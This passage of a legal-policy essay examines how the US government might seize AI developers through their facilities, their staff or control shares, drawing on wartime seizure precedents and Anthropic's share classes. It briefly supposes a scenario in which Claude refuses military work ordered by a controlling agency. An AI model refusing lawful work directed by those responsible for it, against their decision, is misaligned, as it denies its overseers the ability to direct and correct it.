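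Even so, the government would need to choose the order's recipient carefully, because large companies often hold their data centres through subsidiaries. SpaceX owns xAI, for example, and SpaceX or another of its subsidiaries may hold a particular site. Section 18 defines a "person" to include any "form of business organization", which might cover a whole corporate group, but it would be safer to send the order to the company that operates the building.

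Meta's campus in Louisiana is a harder case. In 2025 Meta sold most of it to funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, kept a fifth, and agreed to lease the campus back. Because Meta is the tenant, the campus probably counts as its facility unless "facility" is read to require strict ownership.

Seizing a data centre can also harm a rival developer that rents it and has refused no order. Google sells computing to Anthropic, and SpaceX has let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1. If SpaceX refused an order for servers carrying Grok, its own model, section 18 would let the President take "any" SpaceX facility, including Colossus 1. Under *Omnia*, the agency that took over could probably shut down Anthropic's work there without paying Anthropic.

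## Staff who can quit

Agencies that ran wartime seizures usually had to get strikers back to work, and they nearly always succeeded. WestExec, a consulting firm, reprints a count of more than four dozen seizures in labour disputes during the Second World War. *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948) quotes the labour economist Edwin Witte, who found that strikers always went back to work under seizure, except for the anthracite coal miners in 1945. Witte added that no law compelled them to return, and that it was often doubtful until the last minute whether they would.

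Section 18 gives the President power over facilities but no power to keep anyone working in them, so a seizure depends on staff choosing to stay. An agency that seized an AI developer would need its researchers to keep working, and many of them could quickly find other jobs.

### Why the strikers went back

Strikers wanted better terms in jobs they meant to keep, and a seizure often brought those terms closer. If a company had defied the War Labor Board, as Montgomery Ward had, the agency in charge could carry out the board's orders itself. Workers at S. A. Woods, a Boston company that made shells, did not even strike, because the board had assured their union that the government would enforce its order. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959), an official history by Fairchild and Grossman, describes how the Army took the plants in August 1942, failed to win over the owners, and hired a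 Texas maker of cotton machinery to run them on the union's terms for the rest of the war. Much of its account comes from *Industrialists in Olive Drab*, a history by John Ohly, a War Department official who worked on the seizures.

Seizure also changed very little for workers. They kept their wages, pensions and union membership, and did not become civil servants. Willcox and Landis write that the outward signs of government control and an appeal to patriotism were usually enough to end a strike.

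The government could also threaten workers. When members of a machinists' union refused to work overtime, officials denied them extra petrol coupons. The Secretary of the Navy threatened to deny disciplined workers the clearance they would need to get another job.

In at least two cases workers returned without getting what they wanted. In November 1943 a breakaway union of skilled workers at the leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, ignored a personal appeal from Roosevelt to end its strike. After the Army took over, 82 per cent of the workforce reported when the plants reopened. In August 1944 white transit workers in Philadelphia struck because Black colleagues were training to drive the trams. The Army took over the system, threatened younger strikers with the draft, and dismissed 24 people who did not return, and Black drivers were at work by 17 August.

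These cases show that seizure could work even when employees opposed it, but the Philadelphia strikers had few other jobs to go to. Wartime controls made it hard to change jobs, and a man who left essential work could be drafted. The government has no comparable way to keep AI researchers in their jobs today.

### North American Aviation

In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, workers at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, near Los Angeles, struck for higher pay while federal mediators were still considering their case. The plant produced a fifth of the country's planes, according to a photograph caption in the Calisphere archive (1941). Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2025) reports that the strikers' national union, the United Automobile Workers, and its parent federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, both supported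 the Army's intervention.

On the morning of 9 June, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8773* (1941) directed the Secretary of War to take over the plant and protect workers who returned. Colonel Bradshaw, the commander on the spot, reported by telegram, "Strike broken wide open. Employees streaming in" (*Army Takes Over Plant*, a New Zealand newspaper report in Papers Past). Two days later 7,000 day-shift workers were back, with soldiers outside to keep pickets away. Fairchild and Grossman write that production was normal within three days and that the Army left after three weeks.

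The Pittsburgh Press' *Aviation plant strikers may lose draft deferment* (1941) reported that three local draft boards were ready to reclassify almost 100 strikers, who risked losing their exemption from the draft. One board had already sent notices for medical examinations, reasoning that a man on strike was no longer an aircraft worker. The strikers also gained by going back to work, as on 1 July they approved a contract with the raises they had demanded, according to the article *FDR Forced to Send in Military During 1941 North American Aviation Strike*.

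Robert Jackson defended the seizure as Attorney General and said the strike was closer to an insurrection. Eleven years later, when he was a Supreme Court justice, the government cited that defence to him in the steel case. He replied that the two seizures were different and that his arguments as an advocate did not bind him as a judge.

### The coal miners and John L. Lewis

The coal miners were harder to manage because they had a strong union whose leader, John L. Lewis, was willing to defy the President in wartime. Nearly 500,000 miners struck in the spring of 1943, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. Roosevelt seized the mines on 1 May and the miners went back, but in June they struck twice more at mines the government already held. After another strike and a second seizure in November, Harold Ickes and Lewis agreed on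 terms that paid miners for time spent travelling underground. Fairchild and Grossman record that the coal industry lost more than nine million working days to strikes that year.

Truman seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946, during a national strike. His Secretary of the Interior, Julius Krug, negotiated with John L. Lewis, the miners' union leader, and agreed to a pay rise and a welfare fund, which mine operators paid for by the ton. That autumn Lewis tried and failed to reopen the agreement. He then announced that the union would consider it ended on 20 November, which miners understood as a call to strike. A federal judge, T. Alan Goldsborough, ordered him to withdraw the announcement. Lewis ignored the order, and about 400,000 miners walked out. Goldsborough fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million for contempt, and Lewis sent the miners back in early December.

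In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (March 1947), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt findings. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 generally barred federal judges from forbidding strikes in disputes between employers and workers. Chief Justice Fred Vinson held that the miners could not rely on it because the government had become their employer when it took the mines. He reduced the union's fine to $700,000, provided the union withdrew its announcement. The government returned the mines at the end of June, when its wartime power to seize them ran out.

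The ruling would help an agency facing a strike by an organised workforce, since a judge could fine the union and its president. But Goldsborough did not order any miner to dig coal. Frontier researchers have no union leader like Lewis to call them out on strike, so a court would have nobody to fine if they left one at a time.

### Leaving one at a time

Strikers stop work together to get better terms and expect to come back, while a person who resigns ends the job. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 made it a crime to instigate a strike at a plant in government possession, but provided that nobody broke the law merely by ceasing to work. Willcox and Landis found the same distinction in the state laws of the 1940s that restricted strikes in essential industries. Those laws all prohibited concerted stoppages during seizure or government arbitration but let individuals quit.

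Congress repeated the protection in 1947 in the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets the government ask a judge to halt a strike for up to 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. Under 29 U.S.C. § 143, nothing in that law requires an individual employee to work without consent or makes it illegal for one to quit, and no court may order an employee to work without consent. Under the same section, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike. A researcher who thought a model might endanger the public could still resign, but would probably get no help from that clause, since it concerns dangers at the workplace.

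Congress had to consider the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude" in 1865, except as punishment for a crime. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court used the amendment to strike down a Florida law that made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then fail to do the work. Justice Jackson wrote that a worker's defence against bad pay or treatment is generally "the right to change employers". A company can sue an employee who breaks a contract and may recover a signing bonus, but no American court will order the employee to return to work.

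The difficult case is a group that resigns together. During the war, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson and his labour adviser, James Mitchell, condemned mass resignations as a subterfuge, according to Fairchild and Grossman. A judge might agree if 200 researchers resigned one morning and offered to return when the government left. The government could argue that they were on strike, and that *United Mine Workers* made them federal employees, who commit a crime if they strike. The researchers would answer that Vinson called the miners federal employees only for that dispute. They could add that, under the government's own coal regulations, the miners were not federal employees for the purposes of the employment laws. The researchers would have the better argument, and it would be hard to describe any who had started work for a rival as strikers.

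### Drafting the people who leave

Truman came close to treating strikers as conscripts. He seized the railways on 17 May 1946 to stop a national strike, but two unions struck anyway six days later. EBSCO's *Truman Orders Seizure of the Railroads* describes a complete paralysis of rail traffic. On 25 May he asked Congress for power to draft workers who struck against the government into the armed forces. While he was speaking, he received a note saying that the unions had settled. The House still passed his bill that evening by 306 votes to 13, but four days later the Senate voted 70 to 13 to remove the draft provision.

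Congress had also declined to conscript civilian labour during the war itself. Grenville Clark, the lawyer behind the 1940 draft, proposed requiring national service from all able-bodied men and women between 18 and 65, as Britain already did. Secretary of War Henry Stimson supported him and Roosevelt eventually asked for such a law, but no bill passed both houses.

If Congress changed its mind and wanted to draft AI researchers, it would have to pass a new act aimed at particular skills. The President's general power to draft people ended in 1973. Men in the United States still have to register between 18 and 25, but most researchers are older than that, and women and people on temporary work visas such as the H-1B do not have to register.

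In 1950 Congress authorised a draft of doctors. One of them, Stanley Orloff, complained to the Supreme Court that the Army had not given him an officer's commission or the duties of a psychiatrist, but the Court refused to interfere in *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953). It had already held in 1916 that Florida could require men to work on its roads for six days a year, and in 1918 that military conscription is not involuntary servitude. Congress could therefore probably draft researchers into the armed forces and assign them to military computing.

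Congress's power to draft them to stay at OpenAI or Anthropic is much more doubtful. Soldiers, jurors and the Florida road workers all served the public, whereas a drafted researcher's work would also benefit the company's shareholders. Even workers who had not been drafted objected to a similar arrangement when Truman seized the railways again in 1948. Their unions protested that the government had taken control of the employees but not the revenue. Willcox and Landis thought the government should take the profits of a seized business, since otherwise its workers would be labouring for the employer they were bargaining with. An agency that wanted to conscript staff at a private AI laboratory would do well to take the profits too, but a court might still object to the draft.

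Conscription would also be a poor way to get good research, because it would take another expert to tell whether a drafted researcher had chosen a promising experiment or one she expected to fail.

### Somewhere else to go

California law helps researchers leave. Under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, a contract that stops someone from working in a lawful profession is generally void. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google in Mountain View, so an engineer can usually leave one and immediately join another. Since 2024 the state has treated non-compete clauses as unenforceable even if the employee signed them outside California. Section 18 expressly leaves state laws on employment standards in force at a seized facility, and California would presumably count its rule on non-competes as one of them.

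Practice differs abroad, where Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some London staff to stay away from competitors for up to a year. Even an enforceable non-compete clause would not give an agency the labor it needs, because the former employee would be at home.

Trade secret law limits what departing staff can take with them. A researcher who copied weights or code would be liable under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but the act does not let a judge bar someone from a new job merely because of what the person knows. The act gives the secret's owner the right to sue, and a section 18 seizure leaves the company as owner. A developer that resented the seizure could decline to sue its former staff, and could even license its secrets to their new employer unless some other law prevented it.

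OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how quickly a workforce can threaten to leave. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By 20 November most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and the number of signatures soon passed 700. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Altman was back within five days.

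Nobody knows how many of the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave would have gone. They were due to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dispute had put the sale in doubt. They also wanted their old company back, so they were closer to strikers than to people who had resigned. But Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, because Microsoft had the computers they would need and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. A seized developer's staff might get similar offers from several companies, although companies that depended on government contracts might hesitate.

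Some buyers have paid for a company's staff without buying the company. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Windsurf, a start-up whose software helps programmers write code. Google also hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of researchers, but took no shares. Most of the roughly 250 employees stayed at Windsurf, which kept its product and customers. In 2024 Microsoft made a similar deal with Inflection, Amazon with Adept, and Google with Character.AI.

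A section 18 seizure is almost the reverse of the Windsurf deal, since the government would get the premises but the staff could still leave. But Google had little use for the rest of the company because it already had its own data centres, models and code. An agency starting with nothing might value what Google left. Another start-up, Cognition, bought those parts three days later, so they evidently had some value without the founders.

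### Shares and visas

Pay would keep some employees from quitting. Developers usually grant shares that vest over about four years, so employees who leave early give up the rest. Now that Anthropic's shares are trading, its staff can look up how much they would lose by leaving. A section 18 seizure would not cancel the shares, and the wartime agencies generally kept private benefits going, so the shares would probably continue to vest. But if investors thought the seizure would ruin the company, the share price would fall and employees would have less reason to stay. A rival can also offer recruits new shares to replace the ones they give up.

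Money may have the least effect on the most important researchers. jhallard, the former laboratory employee who doubts that nationalisation would work, writes that a surprising share of core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He points out that Anthropic began when senior people left OpenAI over safety, even though leaving looked financially foolish at the time.

Researchers on H-1B or O-1 visas are more exposed because their right to stay in the country depends on having a job. If they resign, they normally have up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them, change their status or leave. jhallard expects a determined government to use this, for example by speeding up renewals for people at cooperative companies.

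The Constitution may limit the government's power to make staff stay. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Supreme Court held that involuntary servitude means work compelled by physical force or legal coercion, or by the threat of either. Having to give up valuable shares in order to quit would not count, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that threatening an immigrant with deportation might. An official who told a researcher to keep working on the seized model or lose her visa would risk a legal challenge. Quietly favouring visa applicants at other companies would be much harder to challenge.

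The government might also have to turn away staff it wanted to keep. Foreign citizens generally cannot obtain security clearances, so if the agency classified the project, researchers on visas could not work on it unless officials made exceptions.

### What cannot be seized

jhallard's main argument is about tacit knowledge. He says that nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model. Teams choose training settings partly on instinct, results sometimes appear for reasons nobody understands, and a disappointing run can take careful dissection to explain. A handful of people in each speciality know from experience what to try next. An agency can seize files, but it cannot make those people stay, or try hard if they do stay. It would therefore end up controlling a company that was no longer at the frontier.

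He expects the damage to start before anyone resigns. In his hypothetical scenario, staff under government orders stop working late, write more formal messages and spend time documenting that problems were not their fault. They take twice the usual time to deliver the model the government wants. Then three or four important people leave within a month, and the rest lose more time reorganising their teams.

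Workers slowed down in wartime factories too, but officials could measure it. Fairchild and Grossman mention a Detroit plant where two men were making 592 shells in an eight-hour shift until strangers outside threatened to beat them unless they cut production to 550. An inspector could see that drop, but a research team that takes six months over a task may be obstructive, unlucky or working on something hard.

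The Army's seizure of Air Associates, an aircraft parts company, resembles jhallard's prediction. The Army took over in October 1941 after the company's managers refused to cooperate with federal mediators, and it pressed the directors into replacing them. The dispute ended and the Army left in December. Within three months the company had fallen behind on its orders again, and production improved only when the old managers regained control in April 1942. Fairchild and Grossman do not say how much of the trouble came from the change of managers, so the case is weak evidence, but it suggests that even an ordinary factory could suffer from losing the people who ran it. The monks who made Chartreuse, the French liqueur, took a more obviously valuable secret with them when the state seized their distillery.

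Willcox and Landis also noticed that managers could defeat a seizure as easily as workers could. If enough managers refused to take the government's orders, they wrote, the plant would have to shut down. They thought that public duty and fear of public anger would normally prevent this. They also described a Virginia law that prohibited strikes for five weeks while the state trained replacements for workers who intended to leave. Five weeks might be enough to train a ferry crew, but it would hardly be enough to replace someone who has spent years training large models.

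jhallard's best evidence that money cannot simply buy a replacement team is Meta, which hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars. When he wrote, early in 2026, it had still not rejoined the leading American developers. Meta released Muse Spark, its first model from the reorganised group, that April, about ten months after the hiring began. So a very rich company can rebuild a team, given most of a year and its own data centres. An agency in the middle of a war might not have that long.

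His argument matters much less if the government only wants to keep the current model running. A small group of competent engineers could probably do that with the developer's code and documentation, even if none of them could have trained the model. The agency might therefore worry less about losing a leading researcher than about losing the person who maintains the servers.

### When the models do the research

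The best reply to jhallard is one he makes in his own essay. Developers are trying to automate research, and the fewer people they depend on, the less power their staff have to resist. He contrasts a laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated work. The government has long dealt with executives and could pressure each of them. He thinks the government may only have to wait for this automation, although he concedes that the last 50 staff might be irreplaceable.

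In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If that share kept rising for another year or two, an agency that seized a developer might need far fewer of the staff who could quit.

There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, as it acknowledges, and humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and had an interest in looking advanced, although warnings about AI that improves itself do not obviously help a share sale. Even if the figure is accurate, the other 74 per cent may include the decisions that the rest depends on, such as which ideas deserve a large training run. Six months is also a short period on which to base predictions.

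Automation may weaken the staff's position in another way that jhallard does not discuss. A researcher can keep in her head why an experiment failed, but a model needs written instructions and its work leaves logs. As models take over more experiments, more of developers' know-how will probably be in files. An agency with lawful access could copy those files, and a successor team, or Claude, could read them.

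However, if Claude refused military work, as in jhallard's scenario, the agency might need some of the departing researchers to change its behaviour.

The people still working in an automated laboratory would also be easier to identify and harder to do without. Some would be officers of the company, and the threat of prosecution under section 18 might keep them at work until the delivery date, but the section does not make resigning a crime.

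## Taking control of the company through its shares

When the Army ran a factory during the war, the corporation that owned it kept its directors, patents and contracts, and sometimes sued the government. A corporation is a legal person, separate from its shareholders. It owns the buildings and files, signs the contracts and employs the staff. Shareholders have a claim on its profits and can usually vote for its directors, who appoint the officers who run the business.

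If the government chose an AI developer's directors, it would therefore gain much of what section 18 leaves out. A board can have staff hand over the weights from any building, use the company's cloud accounts, license its patents and instruct its subsidiaries. Nobody would have to decide whether a file counts as an article or whose facility a data centre is.

### Whether the government can take shares

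No surviving plant-seizure statute mentions shares, and a share is not a plant, mine or facility. Other laws have let the government take shares. In 1942 the Treasury took about 97 per cent of the shares of General Aniline & Film, an American chemical and photographic company with ties to the German firm IG Farben. The government chose the company's directors and kept the business running until it sold the shares in 1965. But Congress had granted that power over enemy property, so it would not apply to a company that Americans own.

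A legislature can authorize a forced sale of shares. In *Offield v. New York, New Haven & Hartford Railroad* (1906), the Supreme Court upheld a Connecticut law allowing a railway that already controlled another line to buy out the remaining shareholders against their will. Congress could presumably pass a similar law for AI developers, but it has not. A President who acted without one would face the same objection Truman did when he seized the steel mills.

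The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 is a further obstacle because it lets an agency "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if another law specifically authorises this. According to Lawfare, the executive branch has in the past read the act as a possible bar to controlling stakes, although the one court to consider its scope seemed more lenient. The government could also argue that it did not intend the company to act as an agency.

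### Two shares without profits

Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argued nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading that the government might get control of the company for much less than it is worth. He uses the example of an imaginary company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51 per cent would give the government control for $102 million. The price might fall much further if a company has separated votes from profits. At Anthropic, two shares carry control, and neither has a claim on the profits. Porcaro thinks a court would still award something for them, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking.

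The terms in Anthropic's filing, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe them, support his account of the shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of a minority of directors | No |
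| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace the directors who have that power. A government that held the Class T shares could do the same. If it also held the Class F shares, it would choose the other directors and decide most shareholder votes, and Anthropic could not dilute that power by issuing more Class A shares.

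Taking only Class T or only Class F would be risky. In thezvi, Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and the employees together overrule the trust. If the government took Class T alone, the founders and employees might be able to strip those shares of their powers. If it took Class F alone, the trust would still choose most of the board, and the government would need the employees' votes to overrule the trust.

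The government could also gain the use of the Class F share without seizing it. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Four founders could agree, willingly or under pressure, to let the government use it without any court setting a price, but they could not give the government the trust's share.

### Votes that end or convert

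A founder's extra votes often disappear when the shares pass to someone else. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13 per cent of the company's stock but controls 61 per cent of the votes, according to Porcaro, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet's Class B shares, most of which belong to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also carry ten votes each, while its Class A shares carry one and its Class C shares none.

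Porcaro suggests that other companies with unequal voting rights might also be cheap to seize. But under Meta's and Alphabet's charters, Class B shares generally convert to Class A when they are transferred, and such charters usually define a transfer to include an involuntary one. If the government took Zuckerberg's shares, it would probably get about 13 per cent of the votes, and it would have to pay for 13 per cent of Meta, one of the most valuable companies in the world.

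Zuckerberg may soon be able to control Meta while owning less of its value. In October 2026, Meta announced that it would give shareholders one new non-voting Class C share for each share they held. He could then sell his Class C shares and keep his votes. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that a shareholder has challenged the plan in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

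If the company that holds Anthropic's Class F share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the share for nothing. A government that left the share in that company and took the founders' places there would start the 90-day period, and its 50.1 per cent would last about 18 months. If the government took the share itself, the founders might try to start the period by resigning from the company, which would no longer hold anything. The government would reply that the rule assumes the company still has the share.

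Losing Class F would hurt the government less than it seems, because Class T would still let it choose most of the board. It would mainly lose voting power on mergers, charter changes and other matters that go to a general vote.

A private rule against transferring shares is less of an obstacle to the government than a rule that ends their voting rights. Before its listing, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale of its shares without board approval was void. Such a restriction may defeat a private buyer, but it does not normally stop the government from taking property. A rule that converts or cancels a share is one of the share's own terms, so the government would take the share subject to that rule.

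Congress could override such rules in the act that authorised the taking. The government would then hold voting power that no founder could have sold, at the expense of the other shareholders. At Meta, for example, the public's share of the votes would have risen from 39 per cent to about 87 per cent if Zuckerberg's shares had converted. The other shareholders would have a reasonable claim for the voting power they had lost.

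At OpenAI, by contrast, a non-profit holds 26 per cent of the stock and appoints all the directors. A charity has no shares to take, so the government would have to take the non-profit's right to appoint directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated terms with OpenAI before it reorganised in October 2025, and they might object to losing those terms. Because nobody trades that right of appointment, it would be at least as hard to price as Anthropic's two shares.

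### Pricing control

Two ways of calculating compensation give very different answers. The first uses the premium that buyers of listed companies pay over the market price, often 20 to 40 per cent, which would be $400 billion to $800 billion for a company worth about $2 trillion. But those buyers also get the profits, and whoever took Class T and Class F would not. The second is based on what the owners lost, the approach the court took when it refused to charge the Navy for every copy of Bitmanagement's program. The trust would lose a power over directors that it could never have used to enrich itself, so its financial loss would be close to zero.

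Class F is a harder case because control helps the founders protect their Class A holdings. Each founder kept about 3.2 per cent of the Class A shares after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But the Class F share itself pays nothing, either while it exists or when it ends.

A judge would have no sales of similar shares to consult. Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Alphabet's non-voting shares trade only slightly below its voting ones, but that gap doesn't measure the value of control, because the founders can already outvote the holders of the traded voting shares.

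Porcaro is probably right that the two shares would cost far less than the company, but how much less is a guess. A judge who thought the government had taken a $2 trillion company for a token sum might look hard for a reason to award more.

### The other shareholders

The Class A shareholders would still own their shares, so they would have to show that the government had taken something from them indirectly. Porcaro thinks their case would be surprisingly weak. They never had control, and Anthropic told them that the trust might act against their financial interests. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can also put its stated purpose ahead of profit.

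That argument goes a little too far. Shareholders accepted that the trust and the founders might sacrifice profits to make AI safer, but it is not obvious that they accepted the government doing so to get cheap software for the Army. Porcaro himself says shareholders would have an easier case if the government shut the company down.

Shareholders would also have trouble getting a court to hear them. In 2008 the government took the right to 79.9 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A large shareholder, Starr International, sued. In 2015 the trial judge found that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares, but awarded nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. The Federal Circuit ruled in 2017 that Starr could not sue over the shares, because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to bring it. If the government took control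 of Anthropic through its shares, it would have chosen most of the board members who decide whether to sue it.

The duties of a public benefit corporation would also limit those new directors. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would have to follow the provisions on that purpose even if someone not committed to the mission acquired the Class T stock.

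Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce the balancing duty if they hold at least $2 million of a listed company's stock. Judges rarely overturn a balance struck by informed and disinterested directors, and "humanity's long-term benefit" is broad enough to include defending the United States. But a director who worked for the Defense Department and voted to give it free use of Claude would not be disinterested. Porcaro treats the benefit purpose mainly as a weakness in the shareholders' position, but it might equally be their strongest argument.

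### Half the stock, or 5 per cent

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed what he calls a "one-time 50 percent tax", under which the federal government would take half the stock of the major AI companies. He argues that the companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, largely without permission or payment, and that the public should share the wealth and have a say in how they use the technology.

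In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Ilya Somin argues that stock is private property and that taking half of it without payment violates the Fifth Amendment. He accepts that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy, but says Sanders' plan is clearly a taking because the government would gain control as well as money. If calling it a tax were enough, he argues, Congress could take a house and call that a tax payable in land. He adds that companies that illegally copied people's work should face lawsuits from those people.

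Somin's constitutional argument is stronger. Congress can tax heavily, but a demand for half of the shares in a few named companies looks much more like a seizure than a tax. Calling it a tax would also raise a problem, because the Constitution requires direct taxes to be divided among the states by population, and a tax on owning shares, rather than on the income from them, is probably a direct tax.

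The plan would also need special rules to give the government control. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares would give it about a quarter of the votes on general matters and no vote on most of the directors. If it held half of OpenAI's stock, the non-profit would still appoint the board.

Negotiated stakes, such as the one in Intel, avoid most of these objections. Kalash (2026) writes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its stock so that citizens can share in the gains from AI. Kalash would prefer passive holdings in a separate public fund, with limited or no voting rights, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once may go easy on the company.

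Even a small stake can carry power if its terms grant special rights. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government demanded a "golden share", a single share with such rights, as a condition of approving the foreign takeover. According to Lawfare, the share gives the government a permanent say over moving the company's base abroad, cutting planned investment or relocating jobs. A similar share in an AI developer might cover sales of model weights or moves overseas. The government could ask for one when it had something to offer or withhold, but it has no general power to demand one.

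### What the government would still lack

Even if the government controlled the whole board, the company would still own the weights. An agency would need a licence or a contract to use them, and directors who gave them away would risk the lawsuits described above.

The company would also keep its debts. Shareholders do not normally have to pay these themselves, but the new directors would have to keep paying for Anthropic's computing or lose it. Lenders and suppliers often reserve the right to end a contract when control of a company changes. Customers and researchers could still leave.

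Government control might also restrict what the model could refuse to do. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, partly because the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. If courts treated Anthropic the same way, users might claim that Claude's refusals to discuss certain subjects were government censorship. The company's lawyers would answer that Congress had created Amtrak and that the government's control of Anthropic was only temporary.

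A parent company's board normally chooses the directors of its foreign subsidiaries, so the government could try to run Anthropic's Irish company from California. This would work only if the Irish courts recognised the government as the new shareholder.

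## How far a US seizure reaches abroad

AI developers work outside the United States through many subsidiaries, such as Anthropic's Irish company. A company that sells shares to the American public must give the Securities and Exchange Commission a list of its significant subsidiaries, and each one usually also appears in its own country's company register. The British register, Companies House, lists DeepMind Technologies Limited, the London company that Google bought in 2014 and later built Google DeepMind around. OpenAI opened its first foreign office in London in 2023. Anthropic has offices in cities including London, Dublin, Zurich and Tokyo.

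Copies of weights are abroad too, because developers serve customers from foreign data centres. Amazon sells Claude from data centres in Frankfurt and Ireland, and Google runs Gemini in data centres it owns in Europe and Asia. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

Section 18 does not mention facilities in other countries. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so they would probably read "any plant, mine, or other facility" to mean facilities in the United States. Even if Congress added foreign facilities, the government would need someone at the site in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi to let it in, and the local courts would ordinarily refuse to help.

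### Property inside and outside the seizing state

Courts generally give no effect to a foreign state's seizure of property outside that state's territory. Lord Templeman gave an example in *Williams and Humbert Ltd v W. & H. Trade Marks (Jersey) Ltd* (1985), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. If the British government passed a law to take the railway from London to Newhaven and the one from Dieppe to Paris, it would own the English line, but the French line would still belong to its previous owner.

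By contrast, under the act of state doctrine, US courts do not judge the validity of a foreign state's taking of property within its own borders. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), Cuba had taken sugar in Cuba from a largely American-owned company, and Cuba's national bank sued in New York for the sale proceeds. The Supreme Court declined to rule on whether the taking was lawful. Later that year Congress told judges to examine some takings that breach international law, but the doctrine survives, and English courts have their own version.

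A foreign judge would probably accept that the US government had taken possession of an office in San Francisco, but not that this gave it any right to a server in London.

One of the clearest American rulings on the territorial limit is the Second Circuit's *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965). Revolutionaries killed King Faisal II of Iraq on 14 July 1958, and five days later the new government issued an ordinance confiscating the royal family's property. Faisal had $55,925 and 4,008 shares in a Canadian investment trust on deposit with Irving Trust in New York. Iraq sued in 1962 for the cash and the proceeds of the shares, and lost. Judge Henry Friendly treated the property as located in the United States because, on the evidence, only an American court could make the bank hand it over. He held that American courts enforce a foreign seizure of property in the United States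 only if it is consistent with American law and policy, and that a confiscation was not. Faisal's nationality entitled the ordinance to some consideration, but not to enforcement.

Friendly left room for an exception. When the United States recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviet government assigned to Washington its claims to the American assets of Russian companies it had nationalised. The Supreme Court later upheld those claims because the President's agreement had made the Soviet seizures consistent with American policy. Another country could in theory accept a US seizure as effective on its soil. In Britain, though, Parliament would have to pass a law, because ministers cannot change who owns property by making an agreement with a foreign government.

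### A brewery that Cuba dissolved

A seizing state might try to get around the limit by abolishing the company that owns the foreign property. Cuba confiscated the brewery Nueva Fabrica de Hielo in October 1960. Most of the people who ran it fled to the United States, where it had registered its Cristal trademark three years earlier. Its president, Julio Blanco-Herrera, assigned the American trademark to a new company, Maltina, and looked for a brewer to make a Cristal malt drink for Cuban exiles. Cawy, a Florida bottler, began selling its own Malta Cristal in 1968, and Maltina sued.

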